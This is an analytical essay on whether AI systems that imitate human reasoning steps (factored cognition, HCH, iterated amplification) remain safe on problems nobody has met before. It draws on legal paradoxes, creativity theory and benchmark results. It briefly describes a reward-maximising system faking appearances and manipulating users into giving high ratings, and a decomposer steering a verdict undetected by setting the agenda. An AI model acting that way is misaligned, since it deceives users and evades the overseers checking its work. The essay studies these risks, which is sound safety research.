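# Whether choosing how to decompose an unprecedented problem is itself an unprecedented step

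## Imitating reasoning steps, and the objection about who chooses them

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of what people do, so that the system comes to act as they would. When a problem is new to everybody, there is no record of anyone solving it for the system to imitate. One proposal is to have the system imitate the small steps of reasoning that people take on the way to an answer, since the same steps recur even in problems that nobody has met before. The objection is that familiar steps don't produce a solution unless someone, or some part of the system, chooses which questions to ask, in what order, and how finely to divide them. For a new problem, that choice may be as new as the problem.

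A *demonstration* is a record of a human solving a problem, used as training data. An *imitator* is a system trained to do what the demonstrators would do, rather than to maximise a measured outcome.

### Why imitate people at all

The main alternative to imitation is to work out what people value and then build a system that pursues it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, grants that this can work in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. When the task is designing a city or running a company, the point of using an AI is to do better than the available experts, so the system needs a model of their mistakes to know which parts of human behaviour to keep and which to throw out. More data does not supply such a model.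 Christiano thinks that even with unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the problem of working out what the person wants would still be wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person leads, in his words, "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

A system that optimises a slightly wrong account of human values can do a lot of harm because it is good at optimising. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with real benefit. A system that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

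Mimicry is the ceiling in Christiano's argument, but it also has its own appeal. The simplest mimic is the "copycat" of Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. The essay concludes that the idea is more sensible than it looks but ultimately has serious flaws. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a guarantee for a more careful imitator, which keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to hand the decision back to the demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the guarantee puts an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator acting.

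Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the same idea to human extinction and reject six arguments to the contrary. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept extinction, so a system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to tell from one. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues, however, that a competent imitator of human decisions should recover the planning process behind them, in which case imitation would reintroduce optimisation.

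However, the case for imitation depends on humans doing something that the imitator can resemble. Cohen and colleagues point out that a system's own actions can carry it into contexts so unlike those it trained on that the training data is of little use. Their imitator then asks the demonstrator, which helps as long as the demonstrator knows what to do. If nobody knows, because nobody has faced the problem, the imitator can still guess what a person would decide, but there is no record to check the guess against, and the person might decide badly. A commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that humans, and hence imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

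### From final decisions to steps

A person facing an unfamiliar problem usually works through it in small steps, such as looking up a fact, comparing two quantities, or asking what would have to be true for a claim to hold. People take steps like these every day, in all sorts of problems. The hope is that an imitator of these steps could find each one familiar, even while working on a problem nobody has seen before.

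A *step* is a unit of reasoning that the imitator produces in one go, such as answering one sub-question. A *decomposition* consists of a set of sub-questions, their order, and a *composition rule*, which turns the sub-answers into an answer to the whole problem. *Granularity* is how small the steps of a decomposition are, and the *chain* is the sequence of all the steps on one problem. The *decomposer* is the part of a system that proposes sub-questions, and the *solver* is the part that answers them. One person or one neural network may do both jobs, but the objection concerns the decomposer's job.

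*Factored cognition* is the idea that sophisticated reasoning breaks down into many small and mostly independent tasks. The non-profit Ought, which later tried the idea out with people, introduced it in *Factored Cognition* through a thought experiment. Suppose you have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. You would probably fail. Now suppose that during those fifteen minutes you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each with fifteen minutes of its own time, and see their answers immediately. Then give every copy 100 copies. Ought asked what the whole tree could work out and what it could not. It was interested because it wanted to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts, so that machine learning could imitate those actions and apply them repeatedly. Ought's later primer, also titled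 *Factored Cognition*, contrasts such "process-based" systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps, with "outcome-based" ones, in which they supervise only the final results.

Arithmetic is the easy case, since every correct way of dividing up a product leads to the same number and it hardly matters who chooses the split. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a worker who must find 351 × 5019 and can ask someone else for 300 × 5019. If 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 are the other sub-questions, the composition rule is to sum the answers, which gives 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669. Splitting up 5019 as well would give a finer granularity and a longer chain, but the same total.

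*HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the tree of copies extended without limit. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2018) defined it through a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Nobody can build this, but one might build a system that replaces the perfect copy with an algorithm that predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. Such a system cannot be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and Christiano suspected that it would be less capable.

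One reader of the post asked how the recursion ends. It doesn't end if Hugh always passes his question on unchanged. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can answer the questions he is able to and split up the rest. For example, when Hugh faces a mathematical conjecture, he might think he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, and send off three separate questions. But thinking of the right lemmas is a good part of the work of proving the conjecture.

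*Iterated amplification* uses the same idea as a training method. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a human H takes a question, picks a sub-question, gets an answer from the current AI system X, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. X then learns to predict the answers produced by the team of H and X. As X improves, so do the team's answers, which gives X better answers to learn from. The hope, according to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, is that the system will stay in line with its user's interests while reaching state-of-the-art performance.

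To save the human's time, a second model H′ learns to imitate how H finds sub-questions and combines the answers. H′ is a decomposer trained by imitation, and X is the solver. X is trained on questions and final answers, not on the decomposition, so it may come to solve the problem whole, in a quite different way. X doesn't have to be trained by imitation either. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications the team would supply a reward for X to maximise. *Imitative amplification* is the variant that uses imitation throughout. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines it as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

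OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states that the method assumes a human who cannot do a whole task can still, given a piece of it, identify that piece's smaller components. Its example is defending a collection of servers and routers, which a person can split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The split is sensible, but people have long experience of defending computer networks. The example leaves open whether the assumption holds where they have no such experience.

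### A constructed example: the failed rains

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a state sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The next year the rains fail in a neighbouring country, which loses a harvest worth 10 billion dollars. Scientists agree that the particles raised the yearly chance of such a failure from 12 to 20 per cent. Nobody has ever had to settle who owes what in such a case, so an imitator has no demonstration to follow.

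One could treat the matter as liability and ask whether the spraying caused the loss, whether the state was at fault, and how large the loss was. The composition rule, which civil courts use, is that the state pays for the whole loss if cause and fault are both more likely than not, and otherwise pays nothing. Out of every 20 failures that occur with spraying, 12 would have occurred anyway, so the chance that the particles caused this one is 8 in 20, or 40 per cent. Because that is less than half, the state owes nothing, however careless it may have been.

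Or one could treat it as insurance, and ask who gains from the cooling, who bears the risk, and what premium would cover that risk. Suppose the spraying state gets half of the benefit and other countries get the other half. The neighbour carries an extra 8 per cent chance each year of losing 10 billion dollars, so the premium is 0.8 billion a year. If the composition rule is that those who gain share the premium in proportion to their gains, the state owes 0.4 billion for every year it sprays, whether or not the rains fail, and the other beneficiaries owe 0.4 billion between them.

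Lawyers and actuaries answer questions like these all the time. Both splits start from the same facts and neither contains an arithmetic error, yet they give different answers about how much is owed, who pays and when. A solver that imitated lawyers and actuaries perfectly would still need a way to choose which three questions to answer. There may be good arguments for one split over the other. A lawyer might argue that nobody took out a policy, and an actuary might argue that fault is irrelevant when everyone knew of the risk. But the six sub-answers don't include those arguments.

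### The objection in six premises

The objection generalises from cases of this sort:

1. No demonstration solves the problem.
2. Steps of familiar kinds could solve it.
3. Several decompositions into such steps are available, and the choice between them can change the answer.
4. The demonstrations do not cover that choice: they contain no case close enough to guide the imitator in making it.
5. The choice does not itself reduce to familiar steps.
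6. Making the steps finer moves the novelty into the chain without removing it.

Therefore, imitating steps does not by itself make the whole an imitation of anything humans do.

This conclusion calls into question one particular reason for confidence in the system, but leaves open whether the system's answer is wrong or dangerous. The bound that Cohen and colleagues proved compares the imitator with a demonstrator who acts the whole time, and that comparison is not yet justified for a system that resembles people only one step at a time.

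Premise 1 is true because the problem was chosen to be new, though people can dispute whether a given problem really is. The objector grants premise 2 for the sake of argument, and the proposal depends on it, but it is far from obvious. *AGISF Week 4*, the notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, treats it as an open question whether short pieces of work, done without knowledge of the wider context, can add up to an arbitrary task. Anyone who thinks they cannot can reject the proposal without considering the other premises.

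The weak form of premise 3 is hard to deny. Ought itself warned that a worker who "chooses a bad decomposition" can introduce flaws into the whole computation. It is less clear how often two *reasonable* decompositions disagree, as they do about the rains.

The serious disagreement is over premises 4, 5 and 6. One objection to premise 4 is that people demonstrate decomposing as well as solving, so an imitator may learn how those people would split a problem they never saw. Christiano and colleagues trained H′ to do the splitting, and they expect that learning to decompose will often take much less data than learning to solve. However, their experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, and they say the results provide no evidence about messy real-world decompositions.

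One reply to premise 5 is that "how should we split this up?" is a question like any other, so the system can split it up too. Christiano and colleagues thought that a sufficiently sophisticated X might one day take over the job of finding useful sub-questions. The objector will ask who decides how to split the question of how to split. A defender of the proposal can reply to premise 6 that if every step is small enough to be familiar, the imitator does nothing new at any point in the chain. The objector answers that nobody has ever put those steps together in that order, and that a finer split only makes the unfamiliar arrangement longer.

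## What it means for a problem, a step or a choice to be unprecedented

According to premise 4, the demonstrations contain no case close enough to guide the choice of a decomposition. Whether that is true depends on what is new about the case at hand and what counts as close. Something is *unprecedented* if it is absent from the demonstrations in a stated respect, whether as an instance, a combination, or a kind.

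If two 40-digit numbers are chosen at random, almost certainly nobody has ever added them before, because there are about 8 × 10⁷⁹ ordered pairs of such numbers. But the problem is new only as an instance. People have long decomposed written addition into columns, working from the right and adding two digits in each, with or without a carry of 1. There are only 200 different steps of this kind, and most adults have done nearly all of them.

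A problem is new as a combination if solving it requires known moves that nobody has put together before. The failed rains are new in at least this way, because nobody has had to apply climate science, liability law and insurance to a single lost harvest.

A problem is of a new kind if solving it takes a concept that nobody has. In 1494 the mathematician Luca Pacioli discussed how two players should divide the stakes of a game that stops early. Suppose the first to win six rounds takes everything, and the game stops at five to three. Pacioli's rule divides the stakes in proportion to the rounds won, which gives the leader five eighths. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat looked instead at how the game might have continued. The trailing player would have had to win three rounds in a row, which happens one time in eight between equal players, so the leader should get seven eighths. Counting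 outcomes was already a familiar step, but as long as people thought of a fair share as a reward for rounds already played, they had no reason to consider the rounds still to come.

Steps and choices can be new in these ways too, but a new problem doesn't have to involve a new choice. In the long sum, only the problem is new. So premise 4 does not follow from premise 1 and needs its own argument.

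### Boden's distinctions

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden makes similar distinctions between creative ideas. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Her example is a cartoon of Ken Livingstone, a Mayor of London known for his love of newts, with a newt's crest and tail. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within an established style of thinking, such as a limerick that the form always allowed but nobody had written. *Transformational* creativity changes the style itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Boden compares exploring to turning off the motorway onto a small road already on the map, and transforming to re-routing the motorway.

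Her combinational and transformational kinds match newness as a combination and newness as a kind quite well. Exploration matches newness as an instance less closely because it is broad. Working out a 40-digit sum stays within a familiar style of thinking, and so does analysing a chess position that has never come up before, but in chess it can be very hard to decide which lines to examine. A problem can therefore be new only as an instance and still pose a difficult choice.

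Boden also thinks that producing new combinations is the easy part. A computer could pair ideas forever, but picking out the pairs with an intelligible and interesting link is difficult and takes a rich store of knowledge. Similarly, a decomposer can easily list ways of splitting a problem, but a long list is no use without some way to tell which split is worth following.

She also distinguishes ideas by who they are new to. An idea is *P-creative* (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and *H-creative* (for "historical") if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but most P-creative ideas have already occurred to many other people. The proposal to imitate reasoning steps is meant for problems that are new to history, whereas the problems people usually meet are new only to them.

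### People already choose how to split unfamiliar problems

This gives the defender of imitation a strong reply to premise 4. People often decompose problems that are new to them. A student meets an unfamiliar type of proof, a plumber traces a leak in a house with strange pipework, and a new manager works out why a department is losing money. Often nobody tells them which questions to ask. They try one way of dividing the problem, notice that one of the parts is hopeless, and try another division. If the demonstrations record such work, they contain many examples of somebody choosing a decomposition for an unfamiliar problem, even though none contains the choice that the unprecedented problem needs.

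Boden's distinction strengthens the reply. She argues that P-creativity is the important kind for understanding how people come by new ideas, because the puzzle is how a person reached a thought she had never had, whether or not somebody else had it first. A student who mistook an open problem for homework would presumably approach it as she does her other homework. To her, it would be one more unfamiliar problem, and the imitator has seen many problems that were new to the person working on them.

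Even the choice in the case of the rains resembles earlier ones. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many countries stopped requiring injured workers to sue their employers and prove fault, and set up compulsory insurance instead. Legislators debated at length which approach was better. An imitator that had learned from their debates would have seen people choose between liability and insurance for a harm that the existing law handled badly.

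### What the records leave out

The objector can answer that the surviving records are a poor sample of the choices people make when faced with something new. Textbook exercises come at the end of a chapter because the chapter's method solves them. People bring accountants the problems that accountants can deal with, and someone whose problem fits no profession may never find anyone to work on it. People also seldom write up their failed attempts.

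The effect can be large. Suppose people meet 1,000 new problems. A familiar split suits 900 of them, and people solve 80 per cent of these. The other 100 need an unfamiliar split, which people find 5 per cent of the time. If only the solutions survive, the record holds 720 problems solved with a familiar split and 5 solved with an unfamiliar one. The familiar split worked for 72 per cent of all the problems, but it accounts for more than 99 per cent of those in the record. An imitator trained on this record would have very few examples of the situation it is meant for, and would learn that the familiar split almost never fails.

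Learning from students is also difficult because what is new to a student is not new to the teacher. The teacher picks an exercise that the student can nearly do, and has usually introduced the necessary ideas in the weeks before. Boden considers a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to somebody knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl has had a truly imaginative idea, unless an adult was steering the conversation and had already mentioned part of the image. A lot of schoolwork is done with that kind of help, which doesn't appear on the page the student hands in. The teacher has then made part of the choice of how to decompose the problem, but the written work makes the whole choice look like the student's.

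This argument is mostly about how records come to exist, but people who assemble training data also filter it deliberately. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on worked solutions that a stronger AI model had written for logic puzzles. They discarded every solution that ended in a wrong answer, but the rest still contained false starts. The stronger model put forward a tentative claim in about 5 per cent of the remaining passages, and rejected an idea and went back in about 3 per cent. The trained model did each of these about 11 per cent of the time on new puzzles. It also improved at hard competition mathematics, although this stage of its training included none. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 23 per cent.

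So keeping only the successes removes the attempts that never got back on course, but leaves some signs of people, or models, changing their minds. None of the four models the researchers compare was trained on the unfiltered solutions, so the results don't show how much was lost by filtering. They do show that a later stage of training can undo some of what the demonstrations taught. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers to the puzzles, the score in mathematics rose to 29 per cent, but tentative claims in mathematics fell by 70 per cent and backtracking by 80 per cent. An extra reward for unusual correct solutions brought back much of both behaviours and raised the score to 36 per cent.

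The selection objection weakens the reply but does not defeat it. The problem is partly that people have kept the wrong records. They could also keep laboratory notebooks, abandoned drafts, and recordings of people working on problems that may have no solution. These would add examples of people choosing badly and noticing it, but could not add examples of people choosing well where nobody has yet done so.

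### Why "outside the training data" is too weak a test

If a problem counts as new whenever it falls outside the training data, nearly every problem is new. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a standard geometric definition. Each case is described by *d* numbers, which make it a point in *d*-dimensional space. The *convex hull* of the training data is the set of all weighted averages of its points. On a line, this is the stretch from the smallest point to the largest, and in a plane it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A new case is an interpolation if it falls inside the hull and an extrapolation if it falls outside.

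For points spread evenly through a ball, Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that, as *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of *N* training points if

*N* < 2^(*d*/2) / *d*,

and almost surely inside if *N* is larger than that. With 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and with 200 it is about 6 × 10²⁷. (The theorem concerns the limit of very large *d*, so these are rough figures.) Photographs behave in much the same way. Balestriero and his co-authors took a neural network that describes each picture by 512 numbers and looked at only a few of the numbers at a time. With 10 of them, 90 per cent of the test pictures from a large collection called ImageNet fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 it was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent. Since image classifiers work well all the same, being outside the hull cannot be a good sign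 that a system will fail.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that images have many pixels but often vary in far fewer ways. Balestriero and colleagues had already considered this and found that even points along a single curve mostly fall outside the hull if the curve bends through enough dimensions. But the reply suggests a better idea of closeness, in which two cases are close if they are alike in the few ways that matter. The hull can also mislead in the opposite direction. If every recorded building project is either a shed or an airport, a school lies between them, but an architect could learn little from either about how to plan one.

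A past choice of decomposition can guide a new one only if the two problems share whatever made that choice good. The same sub-questions must be answerable in the new case, their answers must not depend on one another in ways the split ignores, and the composition rule must still give the right answer to the whole problem. Column addition meets these conditions for numbers of any length, because place value works the same way in the fortieth column as in the second. A sum of very long numbers may be far outside the training data, but it can be split in the same way as a short one.

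Pacioli's problem is different. Merchants who end a partnership early may well divide the profit in proportion to what each put in, and an unfinished game looks rather like an unfinished venture, so borrowing that rule would be sensible. It gives the wrong answer because the stakes reward winning the game, so past rounds matter only in determining how many more each player has to win. But recognizing that the partnership was the wrong precedent required the same idea that solves the problem. The same worry applies to using workers' insurance as a guide to the rains. Factory accidents happened every year to many employers, who could pool the cost. The two sides would argue about, among other things, whether the rains would have to be similar in that respect.

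### The OMEGA benchmark

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned Boden's typology into three tests of how far practice on some mathematical problems helps with others. They wrote 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator produces problems of graded difficulty, and a program computes the answers.

In the *exploratory* test, a model practises on easy versions of a problem and then faces harder ones, such as counting the rectangles in a regular dodecagon after practising on an octagon. In the *compositional* test, it practises two skills separately and then needs both at once. For example, it might learn to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, and then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In the *transformative* test, the problems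 look like the practice problems, but the practised method fails or becomes too long to be practical.

One of the transformative problems is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The practised method is to try each possible rational root, but none of the candidates (±1, ±2 and ±4) works. Substituting x = t − 2/t cancels most of the terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4, which gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. Every line of the working is ordinary algebra, and only choosing the substitution is hard.

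Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. Dziri (2025), a co-author, reports in a summary also called *OMEGA* that accuracy on the exploratory test rose by an average of 38 percentage points at the practised levels and 19 points at moderately harder ones. After practice on levels 1 to 4 of the common-factor problems, however, the model still got only 3 per cent right at level 5, the same as before training.

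With practice, scores on the separate skills in the compositional test often rose above 69 per cent, but scores on most problems that combined those skills rose by a few points at best. Scores on the polynomial example's pair of skills did not improve. The two most successful pairs improved by 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing even one skill in a pair with a neighbouring one made the gain much smaller.

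On the transformative problems, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points in one group, where the model still used the practised method and the variants were simple enough for it to work. On matrix rank problems, practice raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar sort but lowered it from 70 to 40 per cent on the unconventional sort. In that case, practising one approach seems to have made the model worse at switching to another.

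These results bear on premise 4 only indirectly. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so their model was not an imitator. The problems were new relative to 1,000 practice problems, not to mathematics, and the model may have seen the necessary tricks in its earlier training. In Boden's terms, passing the transformative test requires P-creativity at most. If a model fails it, there is little reason to expect that model to succeed on problems that are new to history, but this model is small, with 7 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better.

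*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives newer scores for two open models, 53.4 for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and 47.7 for Qwen 3 32B, but doesn't separate the three tests. Maniparambil and colleagues do separate them for their puzzle-trained model, and count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. Of 100 compositional problems, the model solved 44 before the puzzle training and 60 after it. Of 100 transformative problems, it solved 45 after the training, but they give the starting figure as 31 in one place and 42 in another, so the improvement may be 14 problems or only 3. Thirty-four of the transformative problems went unsolved by all of their models.

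Models handled new combinations better in programming than in mathematics. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applied the same three tests to programs that simulate bouncing objects, again with reinforcement learning. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote correct programs for 60 to 70 per cent of unseen combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, up from almost none. It stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can combine two features by merging two modules, whereas the mathematical problems call for new reasoning steps. If that is right, models do well at new combinations when the parts come with a rule for combining them, and badly when they have to find one.

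A model trained to imitate might do worse than these models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models trained to imitate target outputs tend to overfit combinations common in the training data. Rewarding correct final outputs gave better results on unseen combinations.

### When premise 4 is true

Premise 4 is false if it means that demonstrations never show people choosing how to split a problem that is new to them. They do, though they show success more often than failure. It is also false if it means that a choice has no guidance whenever the exact problem is missing from the data, since people can add two long numbers without having seen that sum before. The premise is plausible for problems of a new kind, where nobody may know which similarities to past cases matter, and the precedent that looks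 closest may be the wrong one to follow. For new combinations, it depends on whether there is a known way to fit the parts together, and in the case of the rains there are two.

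## How the choice of sub-questions, order and composition rule can settle the answer

According to premise 3, there are several ways to decompose the problem into familiar steps, and the choice between them can change the answer. This can happen even when everyone accepts the same law and nobody changes their mind about anything. The failed rains are not a clear example, because one could blame the different answers from liability and insurance on the law for offering two institutions with different purposes.

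### Three judges and one builder

A customer sues a builder. By law, the builder must pay if the two had a valid contract and the work fell short of it, and otherwise owes nothing. Three judges hear the case and reach these views:

| | Valid contract? | Work fell short? | Builder liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

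Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. If the court votes on the two conditions and then applies the law, each condition passes two to one and the builder has to pay, but if it votes directly on whether he is liable, he wins two to one. This conflict is called the *doctrinal paradox*. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002), by the philosopher Christian List, traces it to work by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager in the 1980s and 1990s.

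The two procedures decompose the question of whether the builder must pay in different ways. One has six sub-questions, two for each judge, and its composition rule takes a majority on each condition and then applies the law. The other has three sub-questions, and its composition rule takes a single majority. Voting on the conditions gives later courts reasons they can follow, whereas voting on the result spares a defendant whom most of the court would let off. The judges' findings about the builder give no reason to prefer either procedure.

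Ordinary patterns of votes can produce the clash. Each judge can answer the two questions in four ways, so three judges can produce 64 patterns. Each condition gets a majority in 16 of them, but in 6 of those 16 most of the judges would still let the builder off. If the judges answered each question by tossing a coin, the clash would occur in about 9 per cent of cases. Judges who nearly always agree would produce it less often.

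### The same questions in a different order

List is mainly interested in groups and people who settle questions one at a time and let earlier answers bind later ones. Under what he calls the *priority-to-the-past* rule, each question gets the answer the group is inclined to give (here, by majority vote), unless earlier answers imply a different one, in which case the group adopts the implied answer.

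Suppose the three judges follow this rule and hold the law fixed, since all of them accept it. If they start with the conditions, they find that the contract was valid and the work was poor, so they must hold the builder liable although two of them disagree. If they start with liability, they find for the builder. If they then vote on the contract, they find it valid and must conclude that the work was good enough, although two of them think it wasn't. If they instead vote on the work before the contract, they find the work poor and must conclude that there was no valid contract. The builder pays nothing in either of these last two cases, but the court's reason matters a great deal to the next customer who signs the same contract.

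The court could even decide the law last. If it had already found that the contract was valid, the work was poor and there was no liability, it would have to reject a law that all three judges accept.

In List's example, the three members of a government each want to spend more on two of education, health care and defence, and each wants a different pair. Nobody wants higher taxes, but everyone agrees that all three spending increases together would require them. If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out a tax rise, approves the increases for education and health care, and then has to reject the one for defence. If it votes on spending first, all three increases pass by two votes to one, and it has to raise taxes against every member's wishes.

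List points out that whoever sets the agenda can influence the outcome. In a system that answers sub-questions in sequence, the decomposer sets the agenda. A decomposer that favoured one verdict could sometimes get it even if the solver answered every question honestly, and someone checking the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

### When a single system has the same problem

A judge working alone would not have this difficulty. List proves that different orders can lead to contradictory conclusions if and only if the initial inclinations are inconsistent, meaning they cannot all be true together. A reasoner whose inclinations are consistent, and who is inclined to accept everything that follows from them, reaches the same conclusions in any order, so Judge B would always find for the builder.

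A group of consistent people has no such protection. List shows that path-dependence is sometimes unavoidable for any method that treats each question separately, gives all members equal weight, allows them any consistent set of views, and always reaches a decision. Requiring a large enough majority would avoid it. For the two conditions and their conjunction, the majority must be more than two thirds, which in a court of three means unanimity, and the court in the example would then decide nothing. Letting one judge decide everything would also avoid path-dependence.

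People aren't always consistent either. List imagines someone who is inclined to accept four claims: young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, this freedom rules out compulsory national service, national service reduces crime, and it is justifiable if it does. This person rejects national service when starting from freedom and endorses it when starting from crime. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the same model to framing effects, in which a person's choices change with how the problem is presented.

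An imitator of many people may resemble the court more than it resembles any one judge. Suppose the demonstrations contain equal numbers of judges like A, B and C, and the imitator answers each sub-question in a separate run, without seeing its other answers. If the question is simply whether the builder is liable, a perfect imitator answers yes a third of the time. If the questions are about the two conditions, it answers yes to each of them two thirds of the time, so it finds the builder liable with probability

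2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9,

or about 44 per cent. An imitator that always gave the most common answer would do worse. It would never hold the builder liable when it faced the question directly, and would always do so when it went through the conditions. Each step matches what the judges do, but the verdicts don't.

The gap can be larger with more conditions. Suppose the customer must prove ten conditions, and each of ten judges rejects a different one. Every condition passes by nine votes to one, although all ten judges would find the builder not liable. An imitator that sampled the ten answers separately would find him liable 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

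In principle, the problem disappears if the imitator sees its earlier answers and continues as the same person would. Once it has said that the contract was valid, it must be imitating A or B, and only one of them thinks that the work fell short. The probability of liability is then 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it should be, and starting with the question about the work gives the same result. So the problem comes from separating the steps, which is also what makes them small and familiar. The remedy also requires records in which the same people answer both questions. If only lawyers have answered the question about contracts, and only surveyors the one about building work, the records don't show how one person's answers to the two questions are related.

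### Questions that nobody asks

So far, every relevant question has been on the list, but an analyst can leave some out. A *fault tree* breaks down the risk of a failure into the ways it could happen, and its value depends on whether the analyst has thought of them all. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) observe that some hazards, such as nuclear power at the time, are so new that analysts must rely on fault trees instead of direct experience. Someone still has to use educated intuition to decide how to structure the problem and which consequences to consider.

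The same three psychologists had already tested whether people notice when part of a tree is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. As Slovic and colleagues describe the experiment, one group of college students saw the full tree, with six named kinds of problem and a seventh category for all others. Two other groups saw trees that kept the seventh category but left out three of the named branches, which were the starting system, the ignition system and mischief for one group, and the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems for the other. The students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. They were told in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

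Students with the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". For students whose tree lacked the branches for starting, ignition and mischief, that share should have been 46.8 per cent, to include the failures those branches covered. It was only about 16 per cent. These students put most of the missing failures under the three systems still shown, whose combined share rose from about 53 to about 84 per cent.

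A second study found the same thing, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought a starting failure less likely. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students. So the omission misled even people who had the missing knowledge and presumably used it every week.

How the researchers divided the causes also mattered when nothing was missing. *Fault Trees* reports that people judged a branch more important when they saw it as two branches. Adding detail to the tree without splitting a branch had only small effects.

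The tree gave the students little help in discovering the omission. Their estimates had to add up to 100 whatever was on it, so the total could not show that causes were missing. The category for other problems invited them to think of missing causes, but they had to do so unprompted, which was the effort the tree was meant to save them. One can make a list complete by definition, for instance by dividing the causes into electrical ones and all the rest, but somebody still has to work out what "all the rest" contains.

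A mechanic with an actual car is in a better position. If the battery, the fuel and the engine are all in order and the car still won't start, the list must be incomplete. The mechanic learns this from the car, not from the tree. Statistics can also reveal an omission. Slovic and colleagues mention that engineers typically did not calculate the chance that a new dam would fail, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled. Anyone could have found that omission by counting past failures.

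An unprecedented problem may offer no check like trying the car or counting the dams. A solver might answer all six questions about the failed rains correctly and never consider that the neighbour could have saved part of its harvest. An imitator that has seen people add forgotten questions halfway through a problem could learn to look for missing questions, but it would have to do better than mechanics do with cars.

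### Right answers joined in the wrong way

The composition rule can produce a wrong result even if the sub-questions are complete and answered correctly. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give an example from addition. To add 1160 and 2245, one could split each number into two-digit blocks. Then 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, and both sums are right. Writing them side by side gives 33105, but the correct answer is 3405.

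Joining the block sums of 1160 + 2245 works only if no carry crosses from one block to the next. With two-digit blocks, a better rule shifts the left-hand sum by two places before adding, which gives 33 × 100 + 105 = 3405. Alternatively, one can keep the joining rule and cut the numbers elsewhere. The blocks 116 + 224 = 340 and 0 + 5 = 5 join to make 3405, and so do 1 + 2 = 3 and 160 + 245 = 405. Joining fails for only one of the three ways to cut these numbers into two blocks. Whether a composition rule is good enough can therefore depend on the choice of sub-questions.

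Shin and colleagues wanted to know when a model can use answers to easy problems to teach itself harder ones. In their main experiments, they trained small models on short problems. A model then answered the parts of longer problems, a fixed rule combined its answers, and the model trained on the results so that it could solve the longer problems in one go. They then repeated the process with still longer problems. This is close to iterated amplification, except that the researchers supplied every decomposition and composition rule. They leave open how a system could discover such rules for itself or check that they are valid.

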